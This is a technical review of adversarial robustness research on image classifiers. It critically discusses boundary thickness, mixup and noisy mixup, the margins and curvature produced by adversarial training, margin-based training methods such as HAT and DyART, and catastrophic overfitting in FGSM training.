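If an attack fails to change the label, i and j are the same class, g is zero everywhere, and the image's thickness is 0 by definition, although it may be unusually hard to attack. Kim and colleagues average only over images whose label changed, which avoids these false zeros but leaves out the most robust images.

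### How the margin appears as a special case

When α = 0, β = 1 and x_s is the nearest point to the image x_r on the boundary with class j, the thickness equals the distance from x_r to that boundary. The whole segment from x_r to x_s counts because g is always below 1 and must be positive before x_s, or there would be a nearer boundary point. The smallest such thickness over all images and rival classes is the dataset's minimum margin.

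A NeurIPS referee objected that the margin is not strictly a special case of thickness, because the margin is a minimum and thickness is an average. Yang and colleagues answered in their published reply that researchers also use average margins. The committee accepted the paper but recommended clarifying how thickness differs from the margin.

### The linear case, and why confidence matters

For a linear classifier with two classes, F(x) = w·x + b, thickness has an exact formula. The gap reaches β where F = ln[(1 + β)/(1 − β)]. For β = 0.75, the probabilities there are 0.875 and 0.125, so their ratio is 7 and F = ln 7 ≈ 1.95. Along the perpendicular to the boundary, F changes by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so

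thickness = ln 7 / ‖w‖ ≈ 1.95 / ‖w‖.

This assumes that the segment spans the whole range of gaps from 0 to 0.75. An image with F below 1.95 starts inside that range, so the part that counts has length F/‖w‖, which is the margin. The thickness at an image is therefore the smaller of the margin and 1.95/‖w‖. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 0.6 and the thickness is 0.39.

Doubling a linear classifier's weights w and bias b halves the thickness without changing the boundary or the margin, and doubling the last layer's weights and biases in a deep network has a similar effect. Thickness therefore depends on both the geometry of the boundary and the network's confidence.

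Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T, adjusts this confidence without changing any label. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that predictions become steadily more uncertain as T rises, approaching complete certainty as T goes to zero and a uniform distribution as T grows. With two classes, dividing the logits by 2 and keeping β = 0.75 gives the same thickness as leaving the logits alone and setting β = 0.96. Lowering T can thus make the boundary of any such network as thin as desired without changing its robust accuracy at any ε.

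*Position* (2025) argues that measures of generalization should respect the invariances of the networks they describe. Thickness, unlike hidden margins, doesn't change when a factor moves from one ReLU layer's weights to the next layer's, but it does depend on the scale of the logits. The boundary volume of Burfitt and colleagues doesn't depend on that scale, because they define the boundary from the predicted labels alone.

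A fair comparison of thickness between networks would first bring them to similar confidence, for example by choosing the temperature that minimizes each network's loss on held-out images. Yang and colleagues report no such correction. Another option is to report thickness for several values of β, which shows whether the ranking of the networks depends on β.

The ranking of classifiers by thickness can change with β, as one referee warned. Suppose linear classifier A has ‖w‖ = 5 and gives F = 10 on an image, so its margin is 2, while classifier B has ‖w‖ = 2 and gives F = 3, so its margin is 1.5. At β = 0.75, the thickness is 0.39 for A and 0.97 for B. B's boundary remains thicker until β reaches about 0.999, above which A's is thicker.

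Even so, thickness can indicate distance. A linear classifier's boundary is never thicker than its margin, so a thick boundary guarantees a large margin. Yang and colleagues prove a related result about how far a boundary tilts away from the one with the largest minimum margin. Among linear classifiers that give every training image a logit difference of at least 1 in favour of its class, the worst possible tilt can't get worse as ‖w‖ shrinks. Every training image must be at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a smaller ‖w‖ leaves the boundary less room to tilt.

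Thin boundaries don't imply small margins. A referee described a classifier whose output jumps abruptly from one class to the other, far from all the data. Its boundary has a thickness close to zero, but its margins are large and it is robust. The adversarially trained MNIST network that seems to round its pixel values may be close to this case.

### Thickness under ordinary training

Yang and colleagues trained several ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay, with weight decay, and with mixup. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and mixup trains on blends of images. They measured thickness during training and then tested the final networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

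Mixup produced the thickest boundaries, and training without weight decay produced the thinnest. Accuracy on the corrupted images followed the same order for every network. The thickness order also held on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and across a wide range of limits and attack sizes. Thickness dropped at epochs 100 and 150, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten.

Confidence alone could produce all of these differences in thickness. Without weight decay, the weights can grow, which raises the logits. Cutting the learning rate usually lets the network fit its training images more closely, with higher confidence. Mixup trains the network to be less than certain about blended images. The differences in accuracy on corrupted images are real, because accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but the experiments don't establish that a thicker boundary caused them.

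A small experiment illustrates why training might favour thin boundaries. Yang and colleagues arranged two classes of points in a 9 × 9 chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between the squares, and added noise dimensions to bring the total to 100. A nine-layer network learned the chessboard pattern, with its boundaries in the wide gaps. They then shifted each square slightly up or down along a third axis. As the shift increased from 0.01 to 0.08, the network switched abruptly to a simpler boundary that ran through the narrow space along this axis. A tiny change along the axis could then change the network's label.

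They also tested whether boundary thickness affects the small, fragile patterns in adversarial examples. One network produces adversarial examples of the training images, and a second network trains on them with the wrong labels that the attack produced. The second network still learns to classify ordinary images to some extent, because the perturbations contain patterns typical of the wrong class. It did worse on ordinary images when the first network had a thicker boundary. The first network's accuracy doesn't explain this, because the network trained without weight decay produced the most useful adversarial examples for training but had an accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 94.3% for normal training and 93.8% for mixup.

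### Thickness under adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks often overfit: they resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. The difference in robust accuracy between training and test images is the robust generalization gap. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 and varied five things that are known to reduce overfitting, one at a time:

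- the initial learning rate, where larger values regularize more;
- l2 regularization, which is ordinary weight decay;
- l1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights;
- cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image;
- early stopping.

Each of them increased the thickness. Across the 16 settings, networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and smaller gaps. The same pattern appeared with training cut from 400 to 120 epochs and the learning rate lowered at epoch 100, and with thickness measured using β = 0.5 or smaller attacks. All these networks share one architecture and one dataset, and most of the regularizers also keep weights small or confidence low.

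Yang and colleagues also claim that thickness can distinguish networks with different robustness while the margin can't. Their evidence about the margin is weak. They measured the distance to the boundary along the direction of an attack, averaged over images, rather than the margin itself. In a deep network, the distance along a long attack toward a random class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest boundary, and the error may differ between networks. They also looked at the minimum margin, but it was almost zero for every network.

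Two networks with different robust accuracy must have different distributions of true margins on the test images. The average l2 margin on training images may well fail to show this difference, but that would be a reason to look at the distribution rather than to give up on margins.

A referee also found it odd that the average margin, which is essentially thickness with β = 1, behaved so differently from thickness with β = 0.75. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with β between 0.9 and 1 and found a sudden change close to 1. The change seems easier to understand in logits. A probability gap of 0.75 corresponds to a logit difference of 1.95, a gap of 0.9 to 2.9 and a gap of 0.999 to 7.6, while a gap of 1 would require an infinite difference. Most of the logit range between β = 0.75 and β = 1 therefore lies in the last few thousandths of β, as in the example of classifiers A and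 B.

### Mixup and noisy mixup

Mixup, from *mixup* (2017), trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. As *Mixup Inference* (2019) sets out the method, the blend of images x₀ and x₁ with labels y₀ and y₁ is

x̃ = λx₀ + (1 − λ)x₁,  ỹ = λy₀ + (1 − λ)y₁,

with a new random λ between 0 and 1 each time, drawn from a Beta distribution. If λ = 0.7 and the images show a cat and a truck, the target is 70% cat and 30% truck, a probability gap of 0.4.

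A network that fits all these targets perfectly has a gap that falls evenly from 1 to −1 along the line between any two images of different classes. Yang and colleagues prove that, with two classes, this maximizes the minimum thickness over all bands of width 1/c. The range from −1 to 1 divides into 2c such bands, which share the length of the segment, so the thinnest can have at most 1/(2c) of it. An even fall gives each band exactly that share. Other functions can reach the same minimum, including some that oscillate.

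The theorem covers only the lines between training images. CIFAR-10 images are typically more than ten units apart, so a perfect mixup network's boundary would be more than 3.75 units thick along these lines, compared with typical margins of about 0.1 in an ordinary network. Fawzi and colleagues found that differences between images have little in common with the directions in which networks are most sensitive. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why mixup also thickened the boundary that Yang and colleagues measured along attack directions. They also leave open whether a network that fits the blends only approximately has nearly the best thickness.

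In early results, mixup improved robustness to FGSM, a one-step attack. On ImageNet, *mixup* found that a ResNet-101 trained with the method was 2.7 times as robust to FGSM as an ordinary one, measured by error rates. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), whose method blends the activations of hidden layers instead of the images, reports CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM of 36.3% without mixup, 71.5% with mixup and 77.5% with its own method. But Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD, which takes several steps.

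Yang and colleagues designed noisy mixup to thicken the boundary further. With a probability of one half, it replaces one of the two images in a blend with uniform random noise labeled "NONE", which is an 11th class for CIFAR-10. The network therefore learns a gradual transition between real images and noise, and the measured thickness was larger than with mixup.

To separate the effect of blending with noise from that of the extra class, they also tested a version called Mixup-SEP. It has the 11th class too, but it blends real images only with real images and noise only with noise. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The transfer attack uses perturbations of 8/255 that fool a different network, a ResNet-110. The PGD attacks take 20 steps, and their sizes are l-infinity limits. (The paper calls 8/255 an "8-pixel" attack, but every pixel can change.)

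| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Transfer attack | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Mixup-SEP | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 11.7% |

On corrupted images, noisy mixup raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.6%, but Mixup-SEP alone gained 3.6 of those 5.1 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a noise class rather than from blending images with noise. Blending matters more under attack, but noisy mixup's accuracy of 11.7% is still very low compared with the 45.8% of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, though that network had a different architecture.

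On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup helped less. Accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 51.3% to 52.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 78.3% to 72.2%. With a larger network, a ResNet-50, the drop in clean accuracy shrank to about four points, and accuracy under the 8/255 attack was 4.3%, compared with 1.0% for mixup.

*NoisyMix* (2022) combines mixup with noise in a different way, adding noise to the features and penalising changes in the model's predictions when the image is altered. The method aims to improve accuracy on corrupted images. The paper gives a mathematical argument that this training implicitly enlarges the margin.

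### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues carried out the most extensive independent test of thickness. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, using three architectures and varying the training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, and the use of extra data and early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, standard adversarial training, and TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training that change the loss. TRADES, for example, penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy.

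For each network they computed many measures on the training images, then used Kendall's correlation to compare each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by robust generalization gap. If thick boundaries prevent overfitting, thickness should have a strongly negative correlation with the gap. The table gives the results for thickness and some other measures. The second column covers only networks with an average cross-entropy loss of at most 1.5 on PGD examples, and the third compares only networks whose losses on PGD examples are nearly equal. The last column gives the correlation with robust accuracy on test images, which should be high for a good measure of robustness.

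| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, PGD loss up to 1.5 | Gap, similar PGD loss | Test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Loss on PGD examples | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin on PGD examples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Length of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
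| Sharpness of the loss in the weights | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.18 |

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in output per unit of input change near an image. Sharpness is the rise in loss after a small, harmful change to the weights.

Across all networks, thickness had no relation to the gap. Part of the reason is probably that ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy on either training or test images, so their gap is close to zero even though their boundaries are thin. Such networks would cancel a negative trend among the adversarially trained ones. Excluding networks with a high loss on PGD examples removes most of them, and the correlation then becomes −0.50, equivalent to 75% of pairs following the order that Yang and colleagues predict.

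Thickness also correlated strongly with the gap among networks with standard adversarial training, the only kind that Yang and colleagues had compared. The correlation weakened when networks trained with TRADES and MART were included. A difference in confidence would explain this, since a logit difference of 1.95 can correspond to very different distances under different training methods. Ngnawé and colleagues found such differences between adversarially trained networks, where the logit threshold that best identified vulnerable images varied about ninefold. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which TRADES and standard adversarial training gave similar robustness but very different output margins.

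Thickness did worst in the column for networks with similar PGD loss, which fit their adversarial training examples about equally well. There it had almost no relation to the gap (0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across groups). Much of its success in the second column may therefore come from its relation to the training loss, which is easier to compute. The length of the input gradient predicted the gap best among networks with similar PGD loss, but surprisingly, networks with longer gradients had smaller gaps.

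Kim and colleagues also conclude that maximising the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. Their margins are differences between output probabilities, not distances in the input space, so their study doesn't test Yang and colleagues' claim that thickness beats the input margin. A large probability margin on perturbed training images means high robust accuracy on those images, which raises the robust generalization gap almost by definition. The same measure had a correlation of 0.60 with robust accuracy on test images.

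They repeated the analysis on over 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks that includes transformers and covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The probability margin, the cross-entropy loss and the input gradient were consistently related to the gap on all three datasets. They don't list thickness among the consistent measures. The study's main weakness is that it measures robustness with a 10-step PGD attack. On 30 RobustBench networks, the gaps measured with PGD and with the stronger AutoAttack were almost proportional, with two exceptions. One exception was trained with the method of Ding and colleagues, which also produced one of the two networks where logit margins did not track input margins.

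Kim and colleagues found no measure that worked in all the settings they tried. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) had found the same for 24 measures of ordinary generalization, and warned that averaging over many settings can hide the ones where a measure fails.

### Thickness since 2024

Recent papers mostly mention thickness as background. *Complexity Matters* (2024) lists it among several measures of robustness and cites Kim and colleagues' conclusion that none is comprehensive. It describes thickness in terms of the distance between the boundary and the data, which is closer to the definition of margin. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) also starts from the lack of a reliable measure, and proposes one based on the weights and the curvature of the loss. *RDI* (2025) criticises thickness and similar measures for relying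 on adversarial examples, which take time to compute and make the result depend on the attack used.

Whether thickness causes robustness, a question raised by the referees of Yang and colleagues, also remains open. One referee accepted that the two correlate in the paper's experiments but wanted a training method that increases thickness directly, or one that produces thick boundaries without robustness. Temperature scaling can produce thick boundaries without robustness and needs no training, since it can thicken an ordinary network's boundary without changing its robust accuracy. Thickness alone therefore can't make a network robust, but training methods that thicken the boundary may also move it away from the images. Noisy mixup can't show whether they do, because it changes the training data and adds a class at the same time. A direct test would be to train networks to have thicker boundaries,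 match their confidence by temperature scaling, and then compare their input margins using a strong minimum-norm attack.

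## What adversarial training does to distance, curvature and linearity

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary several times farther from typical images and flattens it near them. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, and some of that loss may come from moving the boundary farther than necessary.

### How far the boundary moves

Paiton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary around the same 100 CIFAR-10 test images in two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The table shows how many images had a boundary within each distance, calculated from the accuracies listed in the paper. The first direction is the shortest path to the boundary that their search found, and the tenth is perpendicular to the previous nine.

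| l2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 12 | 89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 81 |

The first-direction results correspond to a robust accuracy of 65.4% at a perturbation size of 0.5 and 36.3% at 1.0 for the adversarially trained network. Its median margin is about 0.85, roughly eight times that of the ordinary network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked ImageNet ResNet-50s and found a similar ratio, with median distances of 0.80 for the adversarially trained network and 0.09 for the ordinary one.

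Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about four points. If we join the listed accuracies with straight lines, the ordinary network is more accurate only under perturbations shorter than about 0.01. Using 100 correctly classified images favours both networks, because such images probably lie farther from the boundary than most.

Training against perturbations of 0.5 does not guarantee a margin of 0.5 on new images. For 28 of the 100 images, a shorter perturbation still changed the label.

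On MNIST, adversarial training barely changed clean accuracy (98.56%, compared with 98.59% without it). At an l2 perturbation of 2, the ordinary network was 1.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one 69.0%. At a perturbation of 4, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 had larger margins than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, although the two ordinarily trained networks had nearly the same margins. Different research groups trained the two adversarially trained networks with different settings, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

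The perturbations also look different in the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They become noticeable from about the twentieth direction on and tend to resemble parts of objects. For example, ships that the network classifies as cars acquire wheel-like shapes. One ship with a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, but a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 is still clearly a horse. So no single distance marks where a change of label becomes reasonable.

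### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of 50 directions around an image. They then computed the entropy of this mix of classes, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and largest if all nine other classes are equally common. For the ResNet-50, the entropy averaged over the ten classes was 1.52 with ordinary training and 1.70 with adversarial training. If they used natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to 4.6 and 5.5 equally common classes.

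Entropy rose most for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, and cats, from 1.56 to 1.97, but fell for birds and ships. In the WideResNet-70-16, the average rose only from 1.59 to 1.66, and the entropy for cats fell. Each figure is based on ten images per class, so the increase for any one class is uncertain, but the average rose in both architectures.

The adversarially trained network's boundary is flatter, yet it can be reached in many perpendicular directions. This may be partly because more rival classes are nearby. For at least 21 of the 100 images, the first distance was more than 1 and the tenth no more than 2. By the inequality for perpendicular directions, one or two flat boundaries can't produce these distances, but three or more could. The boundary therefore doesn't need to bend much to be reached in ten directions if boundaries with several classes pass near the image.

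### Margins larger than the training asks for

In 40 of the 100 images, the margin of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was more than twice the training limit. Margins this large can cause errors. For example, if images of cats lie around 0 on a line and images of dogs lie between 2 and 4, a boundary at 1.5 classifies all of them correctly. Moving it to 2.5 gives the cats a larger margin but mislabels the dogs between 2 and 2.5.

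Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions, and they blame this for some of the lost accuracy. Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third version of each image:

1. Find an adversarial perturbation δ of the image x, as in ordinary adversarial training.
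2. Train the network to give x + δ the correct label.
3. Also train it on the "helper" x + 2δ, with the label that a separate, normally trained network gives to x + δ.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula for the helper, and *HALO* (2025) describes how HAT chooses the helper's label. That label is usually wrong, because the normally trained network usually misclassifies x + δ. This pulls the boundary to somewhere between x + δ and x + 2δ. With a perturbation of length 0.5, the boundary should be between 0.5 and 1 from the image in that direction.

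Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. According to *HALO*, the balance between clean and robust accuracy is better than that of TRADES, at a similar robust accuracy. A second group reached the same diagnosis in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022). They attribute the loss of accuracy to "heavy cross-over", in which perturbed images mix with clean ones, and they train for a more moderate margin.

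HAT limits the margin and accuracy recovers, which is good evidence that excess margins lower accuracy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the helper labels also pass on information from a more accurate network, and some of the gain could come from that information rather than from the position of the boundary.

### Training that enlarges margins directly

Adversarial training usually applies one limit ε to every image, whatever its margin. An alternative is to enlarge the margin itself, which requires knowing how it responds to a change in the weights. Let z be the boundary point nearest to the image, so F(z) = 0. If a small update to the weights raises F(z) by ΔF, the boundary moves away from the image by about

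ΔF / ‖∇F(z)‖.

In the two-pixel example F = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the image is 0.6 from the boundary and the gradient has length 5. Changing the constant from −2 to −1.5 raises F by 0.5 everywhere, so the boundary moves 0.5/5 = 0.1 farther from the image and the margin becomes 0.7.

Enlarging a margin therefore means raising F at the nearest boundary point. Adversarial training instead raises F at the perturbed image, which usually lies short of the boundary or beyond it. *MMA Training* (2018) gives each image its own perturbation size so that training takes place near the boundary. Ding and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms.

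The formula also implies that increasing one image's margin can shrink another's. In the two-pixel example, the update that adds 0.1 to the margin of every image on one side of the boundary subtracts 0.1 from the margin of every image on the other side. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured the boundary's speed relative to each image during training. They found this conflict and called it "conflicting dynamics". Their method, DyART, gives priority to images with small margins.

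Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took DyART apart to see which components help. They started from the simpler margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates each margin with one linear step, F/‖∇F‖, and penalises it if it falls short of a target. They then added DyART's features in several combinations:

- a "burn-in" period of ordinary training before the margin loss starts;
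- an exponential penalty, which ignores misclassified images;
- FAB in place of the single linear step;
- a "soft boundary", which merges all the rival classes into one smooth score to save computation.

The full DyART also uses an accurate formula for how the margin changes with the weights, whereas the simpler loss treats the gradient length ‖∇F‖ as constant during each update.

All networks were VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacks used l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. APGD-CE is APGD with the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack combines APGD-CE with three other attacks, including FAB and the gradient-free Square attack. For each training method except the ordinary baseline, the table shows the version that did best against APGD-CE.

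| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
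| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Only DyART made the network robust. In every other network, AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for practically every image, so almost all the margins were below 8/255. The 49.3% in the fifth row reflects APGD-CE's failure to find these perturbations and doesn't measure how far the boundary moved.

Treating the gradient length as a constant may explain this failure. Scaling up the logits does not move the boundary, but it increases the estimated margin if the update leaves out the matching growth of ‖∇F‖. Larger logits also shrink the cross-entropy gradient that APGD-CE uses, so the network would look robust to this attack while its boundary stayed close to the images.

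Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty help, that a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily help, and that accurate margin gradients matter a great deal. I would not rely on the claims about burn-in, the penalty and the margin estimate, because the evidence for them comes from APGD-CE scores. The claim about gradients is plausible, but they never added accurate gradients alone, since DyART combines them with all the other features.

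The exponential penalty is also less selective than its name suggests. It applies only to margins R below 16/255, and its slope is exp(−3R). If R is measured on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the slope falls from 1 to 0.83 over that range, so an image at the boundary gets only slightly more weight than one near the cutoff. This is consistent with the table, where the penalty made almost no difference until its weight rose from 25 to 1,000.

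The comparison doesn't include a network trained with standard adversarial training, so it can't show whether enlarging margins directly works better. Brooks and colleagues report that DyART outperformed standard adversarial training, TRADES and MMA in Xu and colleagues' own experiments, which used larger networks. Xu and colleagues improved their results further with ten million synthetic training images.

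### Margins grow most in the high frequencies

Adversarial training enlarges the margin more in some directions than in others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their frequency-band measurements on networks with l2 adversarial training. The perturbation limits were 2 for LeNet on MNIST, 1 for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and 3 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Margins grew in every band, but by far the most in the high frequencies.

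On CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed how the margins of a DenseNet-121 varied across the frequency spectrum. The ordinary network had fairly even margins, while the adversarially trained one had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. The adversarially trained network apparently stopped using high-frequency features that the ordinary network relied on. Its clean accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network.

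The growth is surprising because nearly all the energy of the training perturbations was in the low frequencies throughout the DenseNet's adversarial training. In the ordinary ImageNet network, the distance to the high-frequency boundary was also already much larger than the size of any perturbation used in training.

The two observations are partly the same fact, since in a linear classifier a frequency band with a small gradient has a large margin and receives little of the perturbation. That leaves open why adversarial training makes the high-frequency gradients so small.

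Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images with low and high frequencies swapped moved the perturbations to the high frequencies and flipped the margin profile. The limits on perturbation size and pixel values were applied to the unswapped version of each image to keep the attacker's task the same. The pattern therefore depends on the images, as it does with ordinary training.

### Small shifts that switch the boundary

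Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that a small shift of the training images in one direction can change the boundary drastically in perpendicular directions. They demonstrated such a switch on synthetic data with 100 coordinates, of which only two carry information about the class:

- The first coordinate is +s for class A and −s for class B.
- The second is −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 or 40 for class A and −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 or 50 for class B.
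- The remaining 98 are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

A random rotation then mixes all the coordinates, as in their earlier experiment. A network can separate the classes perfectly with either a single flat boundary across the first coordinate, which gives a margin of s, or eleven parallel boundaries across the second coordinate, one in each gap between neighbouring values, which give a margin of 5.

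The same fully connected network was trained on versions of the data with different s. Below s = 0.2, it relied almost entirely on the second coordinate. Around s = 0.5, it switched abruptly to separating the classes with the first coordinate alone. The resulting margin was about 0.5 or less, although a margin of 5 was possible, so gradient descent did not find the boundary with the largest margin.

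Test accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, and different random seeds gave the same result. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that let a straight path connect any two points of the same class. The single flat boundary allows this, unlike the eleven parallel ones. But when s is tiny, training has trouble finding the flat boundary.

Adversarial training can cause the same switch. If s is 0.6, a perturbation of 0.3 along the first coordinate moves each point halfway to the boundary. The network then trains on data that look like s = 0.3, where it relies more on the second coordinate.

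In the synthetic data, pushing the points closer together along the first coordinate enlarges the margin in that direction and brings the boundary closer in the perpendicular one. In the image networks, low-frequency perturbations instead enlarged the margins in the perpendicular high frequencies. The synthetic experiment therefore shows that small shifts can have a large effect on the margin in perpendicular directions, but it doesn't explain why that margin increases for real images.

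In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used DeepFool to perturb only 100 randomly chosen training images just across the boundary. They replaced the originals with the perturbed images, kept the correct labels, and continued training. Accuracy remained at 90%.

The boundary moved much farther away from these 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 unperturbed training images. Some increase in distance was unavoidable, because the perturbed images were on the wrong side of the boundary and the network had to move it past them to fit their labels. But shifting the images by one margin increased the distance by much more than one margin.

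Perturbing training images changed the boundary mainly near those images, which suggests that adversarial training has to perturb most of the images to protect most of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare the result to support vector machines, where a few training points fix the whole boundary, but the comparison holds only near the perturbed images.

### Flatter boundaries

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary both between pairs of test images and between a test image and an adversarial example. The flattening was stronger near the images. It was clearer in subspaces that an attack selected than in random ones, as one would expect if the training mostly removes a few strongly curved directions. The same pattern appeared in the WideResNet-70-16, though that test used only ten images.

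Some of this flattening could come from scale alone, because enlarging a boundary by some factor divides its curvature by that factor. The median margin of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is about eight times that of the ordinary one, so its boundary is flatter relative to the margin only if its curvatures fall by more than a factor of eight. The upper limit on positive curvature at the nearest boundary point, which is 1 divided by the margin, also falls from about 10 to about 1.2.

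However, scale alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Sun also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training when comparing at equal distances from the image, although those distances were much larger than the typical margin.

### A more linear loss

Adversarial training also reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the image. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* found much smaller eigenvalues of the loss Hessian in adversarially trained networks, whose loss behaved almost linearly near the images.

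An example shows why lower curvature protects an image. Suppose the loss has to rise by 0.65 before the label changes, and its gradient has length 1. If the loss is linear, this takes a perturbation of length 0.65. If the loss instead has a curvature of 10 along the gradient, it rises by s + 5s² over a distance s, so a perturbation of length 0.27 is enough.

Loss curvature can drop sharply even if the boundary keeps its shape, because the loss Hessian contains the term p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ, which does not depend on that shape. If the margin grows eightfold while the logit difference, and therefore p, stays the same, the gradient is typically about an eighth as long and this term is about 64 times smaller.

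Qin, Martens and colleagues measured linearity over a whole neighbourhood in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). With ℓ for the loss, their local linearity error is

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ of size up to ε.

γ is the largest gap, over all allowed perturbations δ, between the true loss at x + δ and the linear estimate from the gradient at x. The loss after any allowed perturbation is therefore at most ℓ(x) + |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. If all three terms are small, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss much. The maximum has to be found by search, so a computed γ may be too low.

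In the earlier example of a two-pixel linear classifier, with F = 3 and an l-infinity limit of 0.1, an attack can lower F to 2.3, which raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.049 to 0.096. A linear estimate from the gradient gives 0.082, which is 0.014 too low. This error comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, since the classifier itself is linear.

Gradient alignment, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), avoids this complication. It is the average cosine of the angle between two loss gradients, one at the image and one at a random point within the l-infinity limit:

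E[cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))], with each entry of η uniform between −ε and ε.

For the linear classifier the alignment is 1, since the gradient always points the same way and only its length changes. A value near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the best attack direction a short distance away.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Linearity matters most when adversarial training uses a one-step attack such as FGSM. FGSM needs one extra gradient computation for every weight update, while a seven-step PGD attack needs seven. If the loss were linear within the l-infinity ball, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and the extra PGD steps would add nothing.

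Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, described a way FGSM adversarial training can fail, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy rises normally for a while, then collapses within a single epoch. The network still withstands FGSM attacks but has little or no accuracy under PGD.

The failure can happen because FGSM only tests one point per image, at the full distance ε. Suppose ε is 1. The network can lower its training loss by classifying that point correctly, even if it assigns a wrong class to the points between 0.3 and 0.7. FGSM skips these points, but PGD takes smaller steps and lands among them. The label changes at 0.3, so training has left the boundary close to the image and folded it.

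Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradient alignment falls sharply when the collapse happens. They also saw the same failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the loss strongly nonlinear, so the collapse does not require a deep network.

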